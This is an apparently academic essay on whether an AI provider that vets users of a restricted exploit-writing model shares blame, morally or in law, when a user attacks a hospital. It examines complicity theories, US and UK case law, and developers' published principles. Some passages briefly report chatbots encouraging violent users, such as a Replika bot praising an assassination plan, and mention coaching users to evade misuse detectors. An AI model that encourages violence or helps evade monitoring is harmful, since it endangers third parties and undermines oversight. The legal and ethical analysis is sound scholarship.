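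"Knowingly contributes to a wrong" could mean that Calder knows its programme will contribute to some wrong. On that reading, the premise about foresight is true, but the premise about assisting implies that far too many people are assistors. Carmakers, phone companies and publishers of chemistry textbooks can be nearly certain that a few customers will use their products to commit crimes. The phrase could also mean that Calder knows it is contributing to this particular attack. The premise about assisting is then plausible, but Calder's general foresight does not amount to that knowledge.

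A critic can reply that Calder is unlike a carmaker because it judged the capability too dangerous for the public. That judgment is a good reason to demand more caution from Calder. If Calder's precautions were poor or the benefits small, the judgment also supports a charge of taking an unjustified risk. But someone can take such a risk without knowingly helping anyone. Kadish asks in a later paper whether reckless aid could ever be an acceptable basis for criminal liability, which shows how far reckless aid is from the standard case of an accomplice.

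Timing also matters. When Calder approved the tester in case B, the tester had no plan to attack anyone, so Calder could not have discovered one. Lawyers face this difficulty whenever help comes before the crime, and *Beyond the Present-Fault Paradigm* traces several errors to courts that look only at the moment of helping. Unlike a gun seller, a provider keeps helping for as long as the account is open, so what it learns in the seventh month bears on the help it gives in the eighth.

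Ignorance excuses a supplier only if the supplier is not at fault for it. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, hold people responsible for what they could and should have known. Nobody has a duty to discover what they had no way of discovering, and "should" limits the duty further to facts that were worth the time and effort of finding. In case A, if the forger had also set up a false switchboard and a false reference, there may have been nothing more for Calder to find. But if a call to the employer's published number would have exposed the forger, Calder should have known.

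| | A: impostor | B: tester who turns to crime | C: stolen account | D: ignored alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Calder contribute to the attack? | Yes | Yes | Yes, without ever choosing the thief | Yes, and it went on after the alerts |
| Did Calder foresee misuse by some user? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did Calder know, or should it have known, about this one? | Only if a reasonable check would have exposed the forgery | No, unless his later use gave him away | No, unless the thief's use gave him away | Yes, or at least it had strong reason to suspect him |

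### Must an assistor share the misuser's purpose?

Perhaps even knowledge is not enough to make a contributor an assistor. Catholic moral theology divides cooperation with wrongdoing into two kinds. Someone who shares the wrongdoer's aim cooperates formally, which is always wrong. Someone who contributes without sharing the aim cooperates materially, which can be permissible if what he does is acceptable in itself and his reason is serious enough, given how grave the wrong is and how closely his help bears on it. To tell whether someone intends a wrong or only foresees it, we can ask whether his plan would fail if the wrong never happened. Calder's plan would not fail, since Calder would be glad if every tester kept his promise.

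Calder is therefore a material cooperator in all four cases, including D, where it wants to keep a large customer and doesn't want the hospital attacked. Giving thousands of defenders a tool they need is a serious reason to accept a small risk of helping a criminal, but keeping one suspicious customer is a very poor reason to go on supplying him. The cooperation in case D is therefore impermissible, even though Calder has no bad aim. Some writers in this tradition add that permissible cooperators still have to limit the harm that follows. On this view, Calder should give the hospital its logs and help it recover even in case B, where it is blameless.

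Kutz also makes intention central, holding people accountable for what others do when they intentionally take part in it. Calder takes no part in the tester's attack, so on this principle it is not complicit. The principle is more useful for judging people inside the company. The engineer who set the alarm thresholds, the manager who left the team short of staff and the employee who read the alerts all took part in running the programme. Kutz can therefore hold them all accountable for how Calder treated the account in case D, even if none of them could have settled the outcome alone. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, argues for expanding the principle to cover people who participate knowingly, which would include a sales manager who knew about the alerts and thought they were somebody else's job.

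Lepora and Goodin count a person as complicit if he knowingly contributes to wrongdoing, whether or not he shares the wrongdoer's purpose. In their view, sharing it makes his complicity worse. Hugo Slim's review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, explains that they set the threshold low so that people recognise early that they have "a case to answer", before they get into the habit of denying it. Having a case to answer does not mean having done the wrong thing. Slim mentions Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the German war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust.

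Lepora and Goodin ask much the same of Calder as the Catholic tradition does, a justification proportionate to the danger. They disagree about a supplier who has one. The Catholic writers call the supplier's help permissible, while Lepora and Goodin would say that the supplier did the lesser evil and should still recognise it as an evil. If Calder's general foresight is enough to make it complicit, Lepora and Goodin would expect it to acknowledge the harm it contributed to in case B, where a Catholic moralist would find nothing to repent of. Kutz would find no complicity in the attack at all.

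### Lepora and Goodin's formula

Lepora and Goodin make the blameworthiness of an act of complicity a function of four things: how bad the principal's wrong is, how responsible the helper is for his contribution, how much he contributed, and how far he shared the wrongdoer's purpose. It is blameworthiness "pro tanto", meaning before anyone weighs the good that the helper was trying to do. Reagle's summary gives the formula in symbols:

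`CB = (RF*BF*CF) + (RF*SP)`

CB is the helper's blameworthiness, RF the responsibility factor, BF the badness factor, CF the contribution factor and SP shared purpose. RF depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew he was contributing and knew that the principal's act was wrong. If any of these conditions fails, RF is zero and so is CB. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but is not to blame. CF depends on how central the help was, how close it was to the wrong in the chain of events, whether the helper could reverse it, when he gave it, and what part he played in the planning.

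Cases B and D show how the formula works if we score each factor from 0 to 1. BF is 0.8 in both cases because the attack is the same. CF is 0.6 in both because Calder's model made an important contribution to each attack. SP is 0 because Calder does not share the misuser's aim. RF is 0.1 in case B because Calder knew only that a few approved users would misuse the model, and 0.7 in case D because an employee had read the alerts.

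case B: (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.048

case D: (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6) + (0.7 × 0) = 0.336

Calder is seven times as blameworthy in case D, entirely because of what it knew. The gap would widen if we also raised CF in case D to reflect that Calder could have stopped but supplied him for three more weeks. If knowledge has to concern this particular attack, RF in case B is zero and Calder is not blameworthy there.

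The badness factor measures how bad the wrong is, not how much the wrongdoer is to blame. Lepora and Goodin imagine that Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots another woman. Shooting the woman is worse than making the threat, but Sam is more to blame, because Jim acts under duress. Likewise, if a gang had threatened the tester's family to make him attack the hospital, he would be less to blame, but Calder's score would be the same.

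A helper with no responsibility should get no blame, however terrible the result, and multiplying the factors ensures this while adding them does not. But multiplication also needs real quantities, and nobody has a unit of badness or of responsibility. Suppose we compare case D with a version of case B in which the approved user is a biologist who starts an epidemic. The epidemic case has an RF of 0.1 and the same CF of 0.6, and the badness of the hospital attack is set at 1. Case D then scores 0.42. If the epidemic is 5 times as bad as the attack, its case scores 0.30 and Calder is more blameworthy in case D. If it is 10 times as bad, its case scores 0.60 and the order reverses. The epidemic is worse on both scales, and we have no way to tell which scale to use.

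Shared purpose raises a similar problem, because the formula adds it without multiplying it by badness. With every factor scored from 0 to 1, someone who wholeheartedly shares the aim of a petty theft (BF 0.05) and helps slightly (CF 0.1) scores 1.005, while someone who knowingly gives essential help to a massacre without sharing its aim scores at most 1. A smaller scale for shared purpose would avoid this result, but we would have to choose that scale to fit the answers we already wanted.

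Lepora and Goodin offer the formula only as an aid to decisions, and Slim finds the framework "a bit clunky" but useful. The formula is safest to use when one case is at least as bad as the other on every factor. The ranking of B and D, for example, is the same on any scale, because Calder knew more in D and did no less. When each case is worse on some factors, the formula can list what we have to weigh but can't settle how much each factor counts.

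### Checking and granting as two acts

Case B was awkward because Calder had properly checked the man who attacked the hospital, but had also given him access. On the two-act reply, both facts can count. Granting access contributes to the attack, while the check affects how culpable Calder is for granting it, because it changes what Calder knew and how careful it was.

Suppose two people each lend a car to a friend, and each friend runs over a pedestrian. The first lender checked her friend's licence and made sure he was sober, while the second checked nothing. Both contributed to the accident by lending the car, but the first lender's checks make her lending reasonable. The critic is therefore right that checking does not cancel the contribution. But an assistor must also be responsible for the contribution, which depends partly on care and knowledge, so the critic is wrong that this settles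 whether Calder is an assistor.

The reply is limited because the two acts are not really separate at Calder. Calder refuses access by default, and passing the check unlocks the capability, so the impostor in case A gets the exploit-writing tool by passing. If software opens access as soon as an applicant passes, nobody separately decides to admit him. The company made that decision when it wrote the rule that whoever passes gets in. The rule is only as careful as its test, so Calder can't describe the check as an extra precaution on top of an ordinary sale.

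Another company might give everyone the capability and use checks only to remove known criminals. Both that company and Calder supply the criminals they miss. The open company does so when it releases the model, so passing its check gives a user nothing new, and missing a criminal is only a failure to prevent misuse. Calder supplies a criminal when he passes its check. Calder, the more restrictive company, looks worse only if we ignore the open company's release.

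The two-act reply therefore works only if the check suits the danger. If the main risk is a skilled insider, Calder gains little by pointing out that the insider's papers were genuine. A separate argument is that checking might make Calder more culpable by giving it knowledge or a duty it would otherwise lack.

### The companies' own principles on facilitated harm

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published principles for harm that other people do with a model's help. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values that Anthropic trains Claude to have, asks Claude to hold direct harms to a higher standard than harms that come about through a third party's free actions. It considers a locksmith who breaks into a house more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a student who then breaks into a house. On Blomberg's view, the student's free choice does not by itself lower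 the teacher's blame, so the difference would need another explanation. It might be the teacher's innocent purpose and his ignorance of the student's plans.

*Refusing to Treat Sexual Dysfunction in Sex Offenders* says that ordinary medical morality seems to treat complicity as much less serious than doing the wrong oneself, but supports the view that true medical morality would give complicity more weight. If that is right, a provider should not rely heavily on the mere fact that somebody else carried out the attack.

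Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing, Anthropic asks it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the best response across all of them. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, because they are so dangerous, but it can answer others even if most senders mean harm, because the harm is small. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* describes an example in which Claude should treat questions about household chemicals differently depending on their wording. Anthropic also holds that when people give false context to get help, at least part of the responsibility for the harm shifts to them.

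OpenAI took a similar view in the May 2024 first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In one example, a user asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting, then explains that he runs a small shop and wants to prevent it. The model can describe common methods for him to watch for. If he turns out to be a thief, OpenAI regards this as misuse by a person, not misbehaviour by the AI, and can act against his account under its usage policies.

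These principles guide a model's conduct, and a company can't simply apply them to itself. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the constitution as, in practice, a tool for alignment rather than a binding statement of Anthropic's beliefs or a source of legal liability. An essay in Lawfare criticises the constitution for giving Anthropic ultimate authority over Claude while saying little about the implications for developers and users. The model may also see only the current conversation, while the company has the application, the alerts and the account's history. In case D, Calder would be at fault even if its model answered every request sensibly. Anthropic also wrote the constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so the reasoning may not apply unchanged to a model that only approved users receive.

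Verification does change part of the reasoning, because it narrows the group of people who might be writing. In the invented example, Calder's check cut the share of misusers from 0.2% to about 0.02%, which could be enough for Claude to answer a moderately dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. Verification makes no difference to requests that Claude must always refuse. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, lists help with bioweapons among these hard constraints.

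Verification also changes the argument that responsibility shifts to users who lie. That argument is strong in case A, where the impostor forged documents as well as telling a story. But Calder asked for documents because it did not trust stories, so it can't excuse itself just by saying that he lied. It has to show that its check was good and that the lie was still hard to detect. The lie reduces Calder's blame because it kept Calder from knowing he was an impostor. It would not reduce the blame of a company that had detected it.

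In case B, where the tester applied truthfully, the argument may not apply. His account is approved, so he can ask for the exploit without saying anything false. He has broken his promise, which wrongs Calder as well as the hospital, but he did not lie to get admitted. Before verification, he would have had to invent a story to get the same help. A provider that wants liars to bear the responsibility for what they obtain should therefore have approved users name the target and the owner's permission for each job. The tester would then have to lie about the hospital to get the exploit, and Calder would have a specific statement to check.

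## When the law treats a supplier as aiding a crime

Philosophers disagree about whether an assistor must share the misuser's purpose, but American criminal law mostly requires it. A prosecutor who charged Calder with aiding the hospital attack would have to prove that Calder helped and did so with a guilty state of mind. Cases against suppliers usually fail because the prosecutor can't prove the state of mind.

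Almost anything can count as help. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) gives an example from English law in which someone announces that he is going to kill a man's wife and the husband replies "oh goody", which is enough encouragement to make the husband an accessory. Opening an account for a hacker is much more help than that. Doing nothing usually doesn't count, so a passer-by who watches a robbery without calling the police is not an accomplice unless he had a legal duty to act.

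In 1938, Judge Learned Hand gave the usual American test for a helper's state of mind. The helper must take part in the crime as something he wishes to bring about, and must try by his actions to make it succeed. A shopkeeper who sells a crowbar to a suspicious customer doesn't meet this test, because he wants the money and would be just as happy if the customer used the crowbar to open crates. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) explains that a looser rule could make ordinary merchants liable for any misuse of their goods, and postal workers liable for the letters they deliver.

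### Sugar, morphine and an answering service

American courts worked out much of the law on suppliers in three older conspiracy cases. Unlike aiding, conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime. But in both, the prosecutor has to use what a supplier knew to show what he intended, so courts have applied these cases to aiding too.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the defendants had sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up at illegal stills around Utica, New York. Some of them probably knew what their customers were doing. One refused to give a distiller credit because his business was "too risky". A jury convicted five suppliers of conspiring with the distillers, but an appeals court overturned the convictions. The Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court because people can't join a conspiracy they don't know about, and a seller may know that his customer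 distils illegally without knowing that the customer has agreed with others to do it. The Court did not decide whether the sellers had aided the distilling itself, because nobody had charged them with that. The appeals court had gone further, reasoning that someone who sells innocent goods does not become a conspirator or an abettor merely because he knows the buyer will commit a crime with them.

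Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a supplier's conviction. Direct Sales sold morphine by post, and one of its customers was John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By late 1939 Tate was buying at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month:

5,000 half-grain tablets = 10,000 quarter-grain tablets a month = 120,000 a year

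120,000 ÷ 400 = 300 times the normal amount

Tate was supplying addicts and dealers. The Bureau of Narcotics had warned the company in 1936 that doctors with drug convictions were using it as a source, and had asked it to stop listing morphine in lots of 5,000. The company stopped, but it kept offering lots of 1,000 at a discount. When Tate ordered 1,000 tablets of one strength and 100 of another on the same form, the company sent the 1,000 and told him to reorder the 100 separately. It attached a red sticker suggesting he plan for future needs and use the discounts. He ordered another 1,000 three days later.

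The Court contrasted morphine with the sugar in *Falcone*. Because morphine is dangerous and the law restricts its sale, large orders or sudden increases can prove that the seller knew of the buyer's illegal purpose, while similar orders for sugar might raise only suspicion. Calder's exploit-writing tool is closer to morphine than to sugar, since Calder judged it too dangerous to release to the public.

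Direct Sales also relied on its paperwork. The law required a signed official order form for each sale, Tate always sent one, and the company argued that what he did afterwards was not its concern. The Court replied that, on this view, a wholesaler could agree in writing to supply a doctor's illegal trade and stay immune as long as the forms were in order. It accepted that a form would have protected the company in other circumstances, without such excesses. A court would probably treat Calder's approved applications the same way, as good evidence for the company unless it had other reasons to suspect the user, in which case they would be a weak defense.

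The ruling also leaves open whether less blatant sellers are liable. In a footnote, the Court said that a casual sale might not be conspiracy even if the seller knows the buyer's purpose is illegal. It added that even a continuing supplier who knows about the illegal use may have fairly wide latitude, provided he does nothing to stimulate the purchases.

The third case, *People v. Lauria* (California Court of Appeal, 1967), concerned a service. Louis Lauria ran a business that took telephone messages for its customers. He believed nine or ten of them were prostitutes and said he tolerated them as long as they paid their bills. The court found that he knew they used his service for prostitution but did not intend to further it.

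The judges then listed facts that would have let a jury infer intent from knowledge. A supplier may have a stake in the crime, like an English defendant who let a prostitute use his room at a grossly inflated rent. The goods may have no honest use, like crooked dice. The buyer may order far more than any lawful business would need, or criminals may make up a large share of the supplier's sales. The prosecution had not shown any of these in Lauria's case. In *People v. Roy*, a companion case in the California Court of Appeal, the operator of an answering service had put two women in touch with each other, and they then agreed to share profits from prostitution. The court let the charge against the operator stand.

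The court added that knowledge alone might be enough for a serious crime. Its examples were an answering service that knowingly helps people extort a ransom, and a petrol seller who knows that the buyer is making firebombs for terrorists. Prostitution was a misdemeanour, so the court did not have to decide the question, and it left open whether knowledge is enough for every felony. A ransom attack on a hospital closely resembles the court's examples. But Calder's lawyers would answer that the court's remarks about serious crimes were not part of the ruling. They would also cite *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's practitioners' guide to criminal liability for generative AI, which gives the general rule that assistance with knowledge is usually not enough.

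### How a supplier's conduct shows what it intended

The size of a customer's orders is mainly evidence of what the supplier knew. Heavy use of an AI model doesn't prove much, because penetration testers routinely request many exploits. The equivalent of Tate's orders would be a two-person testing firm's requests for working attacks on 300 unrelated hospitals in a year. If Calder's sales staff then offered the firm a discount to do more, a prosecutor could argue that Calder wanted the firm's business to grow, whatever that business was.

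Tailoring a service to criminals is stronger evidence of purpose. In one of two federal prosecutions that Just Security compares, prosecutors said employees of the advertising site Backpage removed explicit offers of sex for money from advertisements before publishing the ads, and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Two executives pleaded guilty, and three others were convicted at trial.

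FedEx, by contrast, delivered drugs for online pharmacies that, according to the charges, sold them without valid prescriptions. Prosecutors said the company kept delivering despite several official warnings and the arrests of pharmacy owners. But FedEx gave these pharmacies the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial without explaining why, after the judge had reportedly doubted that they could prove intent. The dismissal did not establish that carriers may ignore warnings, and FedEx's competitor UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations.

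OpenAI and Anthropic also tailor their services, but to the needs of defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses fewer requests because legitimate testers need the answers, and this kind of tailoring is evidence of a lawful purpose. It would be different if a support worker at Calder taught a user how to word his requests so that the detectors missed them, because an honest tester has little use for that advice.

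Continued supply after a warning shows that the supplier knew or had reason to know about the crime. By itself, it doesn't show that the supplier wanted the crime to succeed, which is why Lauria escaped liability. It counts more heavily against the supplier when combined with one of the other facts, such as charging the suspicious customer a higher price.

Refusing to look doesn't always protect a supplier, because courts often treat wilful blindness as knowledge. The Supreme Court defined wilful blindness in a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech*. Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough.

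Calder's staff in case A are wilfully blind if they strongly suspect that the employer's letter is a forgery and decide not to ring the employer because the answer might lose them a sale. A manager who tells a team to stop reading the alerts about one worrying customer is also more than careless, unlike a team that is too busy to read its alerts. Wilful blindness only replaces proof of knowledge, so if the crime also requires a purpose to help, the prosecutor still has to prove that purpose.

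### Three recent Supreme Court rulings

*Twitter* arose from a 2017 attack in which a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of the Islamic State (ISIS). The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a US law that lets victims recover money from anyone who aids an act of terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising funds on their platforms and did too little to stop it.

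The Court asked whether the companies had consciously and culpably taken part in the attack. Judges weigh factors including the amount of help, how long it lasted, and the helper's relationship with the wrongdoer. The more direct the help, the less evidence of a guilty mind they require. The Court ruled unanimously against the family. The companies had treated ISIS like their billions of other users, had screened little or no content before users posted it, and had no alleged connection with this particular attack.

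Mexico's government brought a similar claim against seven American gun manufacturers. A federal statute shields manufacturers from most lawsuits over the criminal misuse of guns, but makes an exception for those that knowingly break gun-sale laws. Mexico argued that the manufacturers fell within the exception because they had aided dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, which draws three principles from earlier cases. Aiding normally concerns specific crimes, and someone accused of aiding a whole category of crime must have helped in a pervasive and culpable way. Failing to act rarely counts as aiding. A merchant's routine business is also unlikely to count merely because it sometimes helps a criminal.

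All nine Supreme Court justices ruled against Mexico in its suit against gun manufacturers in June 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Mexico had not named the rogue dealers or identified any illegal sale that a manufacturer had helped with. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico itself said the manufacturers supplied good and bad dealers on equal terms.

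In the third ruling, a copyright case, music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider whose subscribers had illegally copied songs. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), the companies relied on more than 163,000 infringement notices. They accused Cox of keeping repeat offenders for their subscription fees while cutting off customers who didn't pay. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion in damages.

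The Supreme Court ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, a provider is liable only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can show this intent only by proving that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* explains that a service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial lawful use. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Ochoa reports that Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson would have kept an older rule that covers anyone who knows of an infringement and contributes materially to it.

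### Would these rulings protect a verifying provider?

*Cox* would give Calder the strongest protection. Calder has tailored a model for penetration testers, but the ruling uses "tailored" narrowly, and authorised testing is a substantial lawful use. Cox won even though it kept serving accounts after thousands of specific complaints, which resembles case D. But the Court was interpreting copyright law, and a criminal court need not apply the same test to an attack on a hospital.

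*Twitter* is less reassuring for Calder. The Court relied on the companies offering the same service to everyone, screening almost nothing and being indifferent to who used it, whereas Calder offers a restricted service to people it has chosen after looking at their papers. The justices also said, citing *Direct Sales*, that a supplier of "such dangerous wares" might be liable for selling them to a terrorist group, and that a victim in such a case might need less evidence of a guilty mind. This passage could matter to Calder if it knew who the buyer was, but in cases A, B and C it had no idea that it was supplying a criminal.

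In *Twitter*, the family also alleged that Google had reviewed ISIS videos and approved them for a share of advertising revenue. That claim failed too, because the family had not said how much money Google shared, how many accounts it approved, or what the videos contained. The Court did not rule out that approval could be aiding. The claim would have been much stronger if the family had shown that Google staff watched recruitment films and paid ISIS large sums for them. What Calder's reviewers saw would matter in the same way.

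The hospital would also avoid some of Mexico's difficulties. It can name the attacker, the date and the account, and Calder supplies its users directly rather than through an independent distributor. Calder also cannot call itself a merchant on the open market. But the hospital would still need evidence that Calder wished the attack to succeed, and Mexico had no such evidence against the manufacturers. Although Calder gives approved users more than it gives the public, the misuser got only what every other approved tester got.

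Because it verifies users, Calder can't argue, as an indifferent company could, that it serves everyone alike or knows nothing about its users. But verification also gives it evidence on whether it was trying to help criminals, which is the question that usually decides these cases. A company that rejects impostors, bans attacks on unauthorised targets and pays people to look for misuse is plainly not trying to help them.

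### Laws that require less than purpose

New York has a separate offence for people who help with a crime without wanting it to succeed. Under section 115.00 of the state's Penal Law, someone commits criminal facilitation if he believes it probable that he is aiding a person who intends to commit a crime, gives that person the means or opportunity, and in fact helps him commit a felony. The basic offence is a misdemeanour, but it becomes a felony when the crime aided is among the gravest, such as murder.

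Much depends on the word "probable". In the invented example of 10,000 applicants, about 0.02% of the people Calder approved meant harm, so Calder can't believe it probable that any particular one of them does. Even among the accounts its detectors flagged, only about one in fifteen belonged to a misuser. The offence becomes a realistic charge only when an employee sees something much more specific, such as repeated attempts to attack a hospital that is outside the user's agreed tests.

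English law on assisting crime starts from intention, but Part 2 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 added broader offences. Section 45 covers someone who does an act that could help an offence, believing that the offence will happen and that the act will help. Section 46 covers someone who believes that the act will help with one or more of several offences, without knowing which. Both sections apply even if nobody commits the expected crime.

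Section 46 is a greater risk to Calder than the New York law, because Calder is nearly certain that some approved user will eventually misuse its model. A prosecutor might argue that this belief is enough for liability, but the argument is weak because the belief is about Calder's customers as a whole, not about what any particular grant of access will do. If a court accepted the argument, Calder could turn to section 50, which excuses a defendant who proves that he acted reasonably in the circumstances he knew about or reasonably believed to exist. The court must consider the seriousness of the expected offence and any purpose or authority the defendant claims. Calder could point to the defenders it serves and to its checks on users, and a court would probably expect better checks for a biology model than for one that reviews code.

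Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply an article "believing that it is likely to be used" for a computer crime such as unauthorised access. An article can be a program or data, so an exploit that Calder's model writes for a user could well qualify. Security researchers write and share exploits as part of their work, and many feared that the section would criminalise them.

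The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes crime in England and Wales, has issued guidance on tools that have both lawful and unlawful uses. Prosecutors should consider whether the tool was designed solely for crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, and whether many people use it lawfully. To judge whether the supplier thought criminal use was likely, they should ask what thought he gave to who would use the tool. The guidance contrasts a tool circulated to a closed and vetted list of security professionals with one posted openly.

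Official guidance to prosecutors on one offence counts checking users in the supplier's favour, as evidence that he did not expect criminals to get the tool. The guidance does not bind the courts, though, and vetting is weak evidence of what the supplier believed after he was warned about one of the users he had vetted.

### Applying the tests to the four cases

| Law | State of mind it requires | Cases A, B and C | Case D |
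|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law on aiding | A purpose to help the crime succeed | No | Probably not |
| New York criminal facilitation | A belief that one is probably helping someone who intends a crime | No | Possibly |
| Serious Crime Act 2007, section 45 | A belief that the offence will happen and that one's act will help | No | Possibly, and Calder would struggle to show that it acted reasonably |
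| Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 3A | A belief that the article is likely to be used for a computer crime | No | Possibly |

Unless its staff deliberately avoided confirming the forgery, Calder is not guilty in case A, because the impostor deceived it. In case B, the tester did not yet mean to commit a crime, so nobody could have believed that he did. In case C, Calder thought it was still supplying the honest user. If Calder had been careless in any of these cases, the hospital might still sue it for negligence without having to prove that it aided anyone.

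Case D is harder because an employee read the alerts and found them worrying. A prosecutor would want to know what she thought they meant. If she thought the user had probably forgotten to update his list of clients, none of the offences in the table would fit. If she wrote to a colleague that he was obviously going after the hospital, three of the four could apply. US federal courts generally attribute to a company what its employees do and know in the course of their jobs, provided they act at least partly for its benefit. If she kept the account open to please a large customer, Calder could not easily avoid responsibility for what she did and knew.

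Under the federal law on aiding, Calder would say that it merely failed to suspend an account, and that under *Twitter* such a failure counts as inaction. The hospital could reasonably reply that Twitter carried messages ISIS had written, whereas Calder's model wrote new code for the attacker during the three weeks after the alerts. Each answer was an act of help, and by then somebody at Calder had reason to suspect where that help was going. This should be enough to prove an act, but it doesn't prove that Calder wanted the hospital to suffer. Without some sign of encouragement or an unusual profit from the crime, a federal prosecutor would probably fail.

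### Inquiries and lawsuits over crimes involving chatbots

The proceedings so far concern chatbots that anyone can use, and most of what the public knows about these cases comes from allegations. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Sheppard (2026), a criminal defence specialist, writes in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* that the gunman had asked ChatGPT that day how the country would react to a shooting at the university, when the student union was busiest and how to use his gun. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation and, when Sheppard's article appeared on 1 May 2026, was considering whether to prosecute OpenAI or its developers. An open investigation does not establish whether they committed a crime.

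Sheppard expects OpenAI to have a defence like Lauria's. It built its chatbot for lawful uses and had no stake in the shooting, so prosecutors could not show the state of mind required of an accomplice, even if an occasional tragedy was foreseeable. She finds this unsatisfactory and suggests that the law might punish the functional equivalent of a guilty mind, where a chatbot has all the information that reveals a likely crime and produces answers that help with it. She leaves open whom the law would punish.

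Private lawsuits can succeed without proof of a crime by the company. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in California. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's paranoid beliefs about his mother. The family of a girl wounded in a February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, also sued OpenAI. OpenAI said after the shooting that it had banned the attacker's account the previous June but had decided that what it saw did not meet its threshold for telling the police. Unlike Calder in case D, OpenAI did cut off the account, and the family's complaint is mainly that the company did not warn anyone. A court would have to find a duty to warn before that failure could make OpenAI liable. The Adams suit mainly concerns what ChatGPT told the son, so it depends much less on a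 failure to act.

Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he was an assassin and planned to kill the Queen, and it replied with praise and reassurance. Police arrested him in the royal grounds with a crossbow, and an English court sentenced him. Krook reports that the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not focus on the liability of the company behind it. Krook thinks a human who had sent the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

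These cases raise the question of whether a company knows what a user has told its model, and verified access makes that question more concrete. In Florida, the gunman's questions may have passed through OpenAI's systems without any employee seeing them. Under current law, the company could say that no employee knew of his plan. When a provider has employees review flagged conversations, as Anthropic does for everyone in its cybersecurity programme, it is more likely that an employee knew of a user's plan.

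## Does checking add knowledge, a duty or a promise?

Checking might raise a provider's responsibility by giving it knowledge of a planned attack, by putting it under a duty to check well, or by leading other people to treat approval as a promise about the person approved. Through its reviewers, a company that has employees read flagged conversations will sometimes learn of a plan that a company without reviewers would never hear about. If only the company with reviewers has to answer for the attack, its diligence has counted against it.

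### What the records tell Calder

General knowledge is knowing that some members of a group will offend. Particular knowledge is knowing, or having good reason to suspect, that a specific member will. Calder had general knowledge before it checked anybody, and a company that lets everyone in has at least as much. The check didn't make Calder's customers more suspect as a group. In the invented example, 0.2% of the applicants meant harm, compared with about 0.07% of the people using approved accounts, including those who had stolen them.

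Checking also does not give Calder particular knowledge at the start. In case B, an employee who reread the tester's file the night before the attack would have found nothing wrong with it.

The file matters because Calder can compare it with what the user does later. In case D, Calder's employee could see that something was wrong only because the user had listed his agreed tests and the hospital was not on the list.

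In the same invented example, suppose Calder has about 9,480 honest users and 7 misusers. Suppose half the misusers, but only one in 5,000 honest users, repeatedly target a hospital outside their agreed tests.

misusers who do this = 7 ÷ 2 = 3.5

honest users who do this = 9,480 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 1.9

chance that such a user is a misuser = 3.5 ÷ (3.5 + 1.9) ≈ 65%

Before the alerts, the chance that any given account belonged to a misuser was about one in 1,400. After them it is about two in three, so Calder now knows something about this user and not just about its users in general. The general alarm considered earlier was right about one time in fifteen, which gives Calder a reason to look at an account but not yet a reason to close it.

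American tort law decides when one person must compensate another for harm. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of that case law, distinguishes "reason to know" from "should know." A person has reason to know a fact if the information he already has would lead a reasonable person to infer it. He should know it if he would have found it out by taking the care he owed to someone else.

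Checking therefore penalises careful companies under some rules but not others. If liability depends on what a supplier had reason to know, a company that keeps no records will usually be safer, because it has less information. If liability depends on what the supplier should have known, keeping no records may be what the company did wrong. That second standard applies only if the company had a duty to find out.

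### Negligence and negligent entrustment

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that injures someone to whom one owed that care. The injured person has to prove the duty, the failure, the injury and the link between them, but not that the defendant wanted the harm or knew it was coming. Negligence is therefore a much more realistic claim against Calder than aiding the attack.

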